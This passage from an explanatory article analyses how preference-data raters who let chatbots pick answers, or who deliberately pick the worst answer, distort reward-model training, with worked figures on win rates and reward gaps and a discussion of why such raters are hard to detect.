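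Fortune (2023) reported that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were already using AI to label data. Cox's sources can establish that this happens with preference data now, but nobody knows how often. A contractor who uses a chatbot to polish a written critique may still have chosen the better answer personally.

If the chatbot makes the choice, however, the developer can no longer tell from the rater's background whose preference the label records. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of raters from two groups, and the first of two answers appeals to 70% of one group and 20% of the other. It should win 45% of comparisons. If a fifth of the raters in each group let a chatbot decide, and it always picks the first answer, that answer wins 56%, and the reward gap goes from 0.20 against it to 0.24 in its favour. The difference between the groups also shrinks from 50 percentage points to 40. The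 raters' recorded backgrounds still match the population exactly, and reweighting the groups can't recover the missing opinions.

Catching these raters is difficult. The contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They will probably make some mistakes. If they more often suspect people who write in a second language, for example, removing the raters they suspect would make the pool less representative.

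A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The deliberately bad choices do more damage because they cancel out honest ones. If 60% of honest raters prefer an answer and a tenth of all raters reverse their choices, the answer wins 58% of the time and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32. Repeating questions could catch many of the raters who choose at random, but it would work much less well against those who use AI. A chatbot may well answer more consistently than a person, as Anthropic's graders did, so a company that kept only its most consistent raters could end up favouring those who let a chatbot decide.
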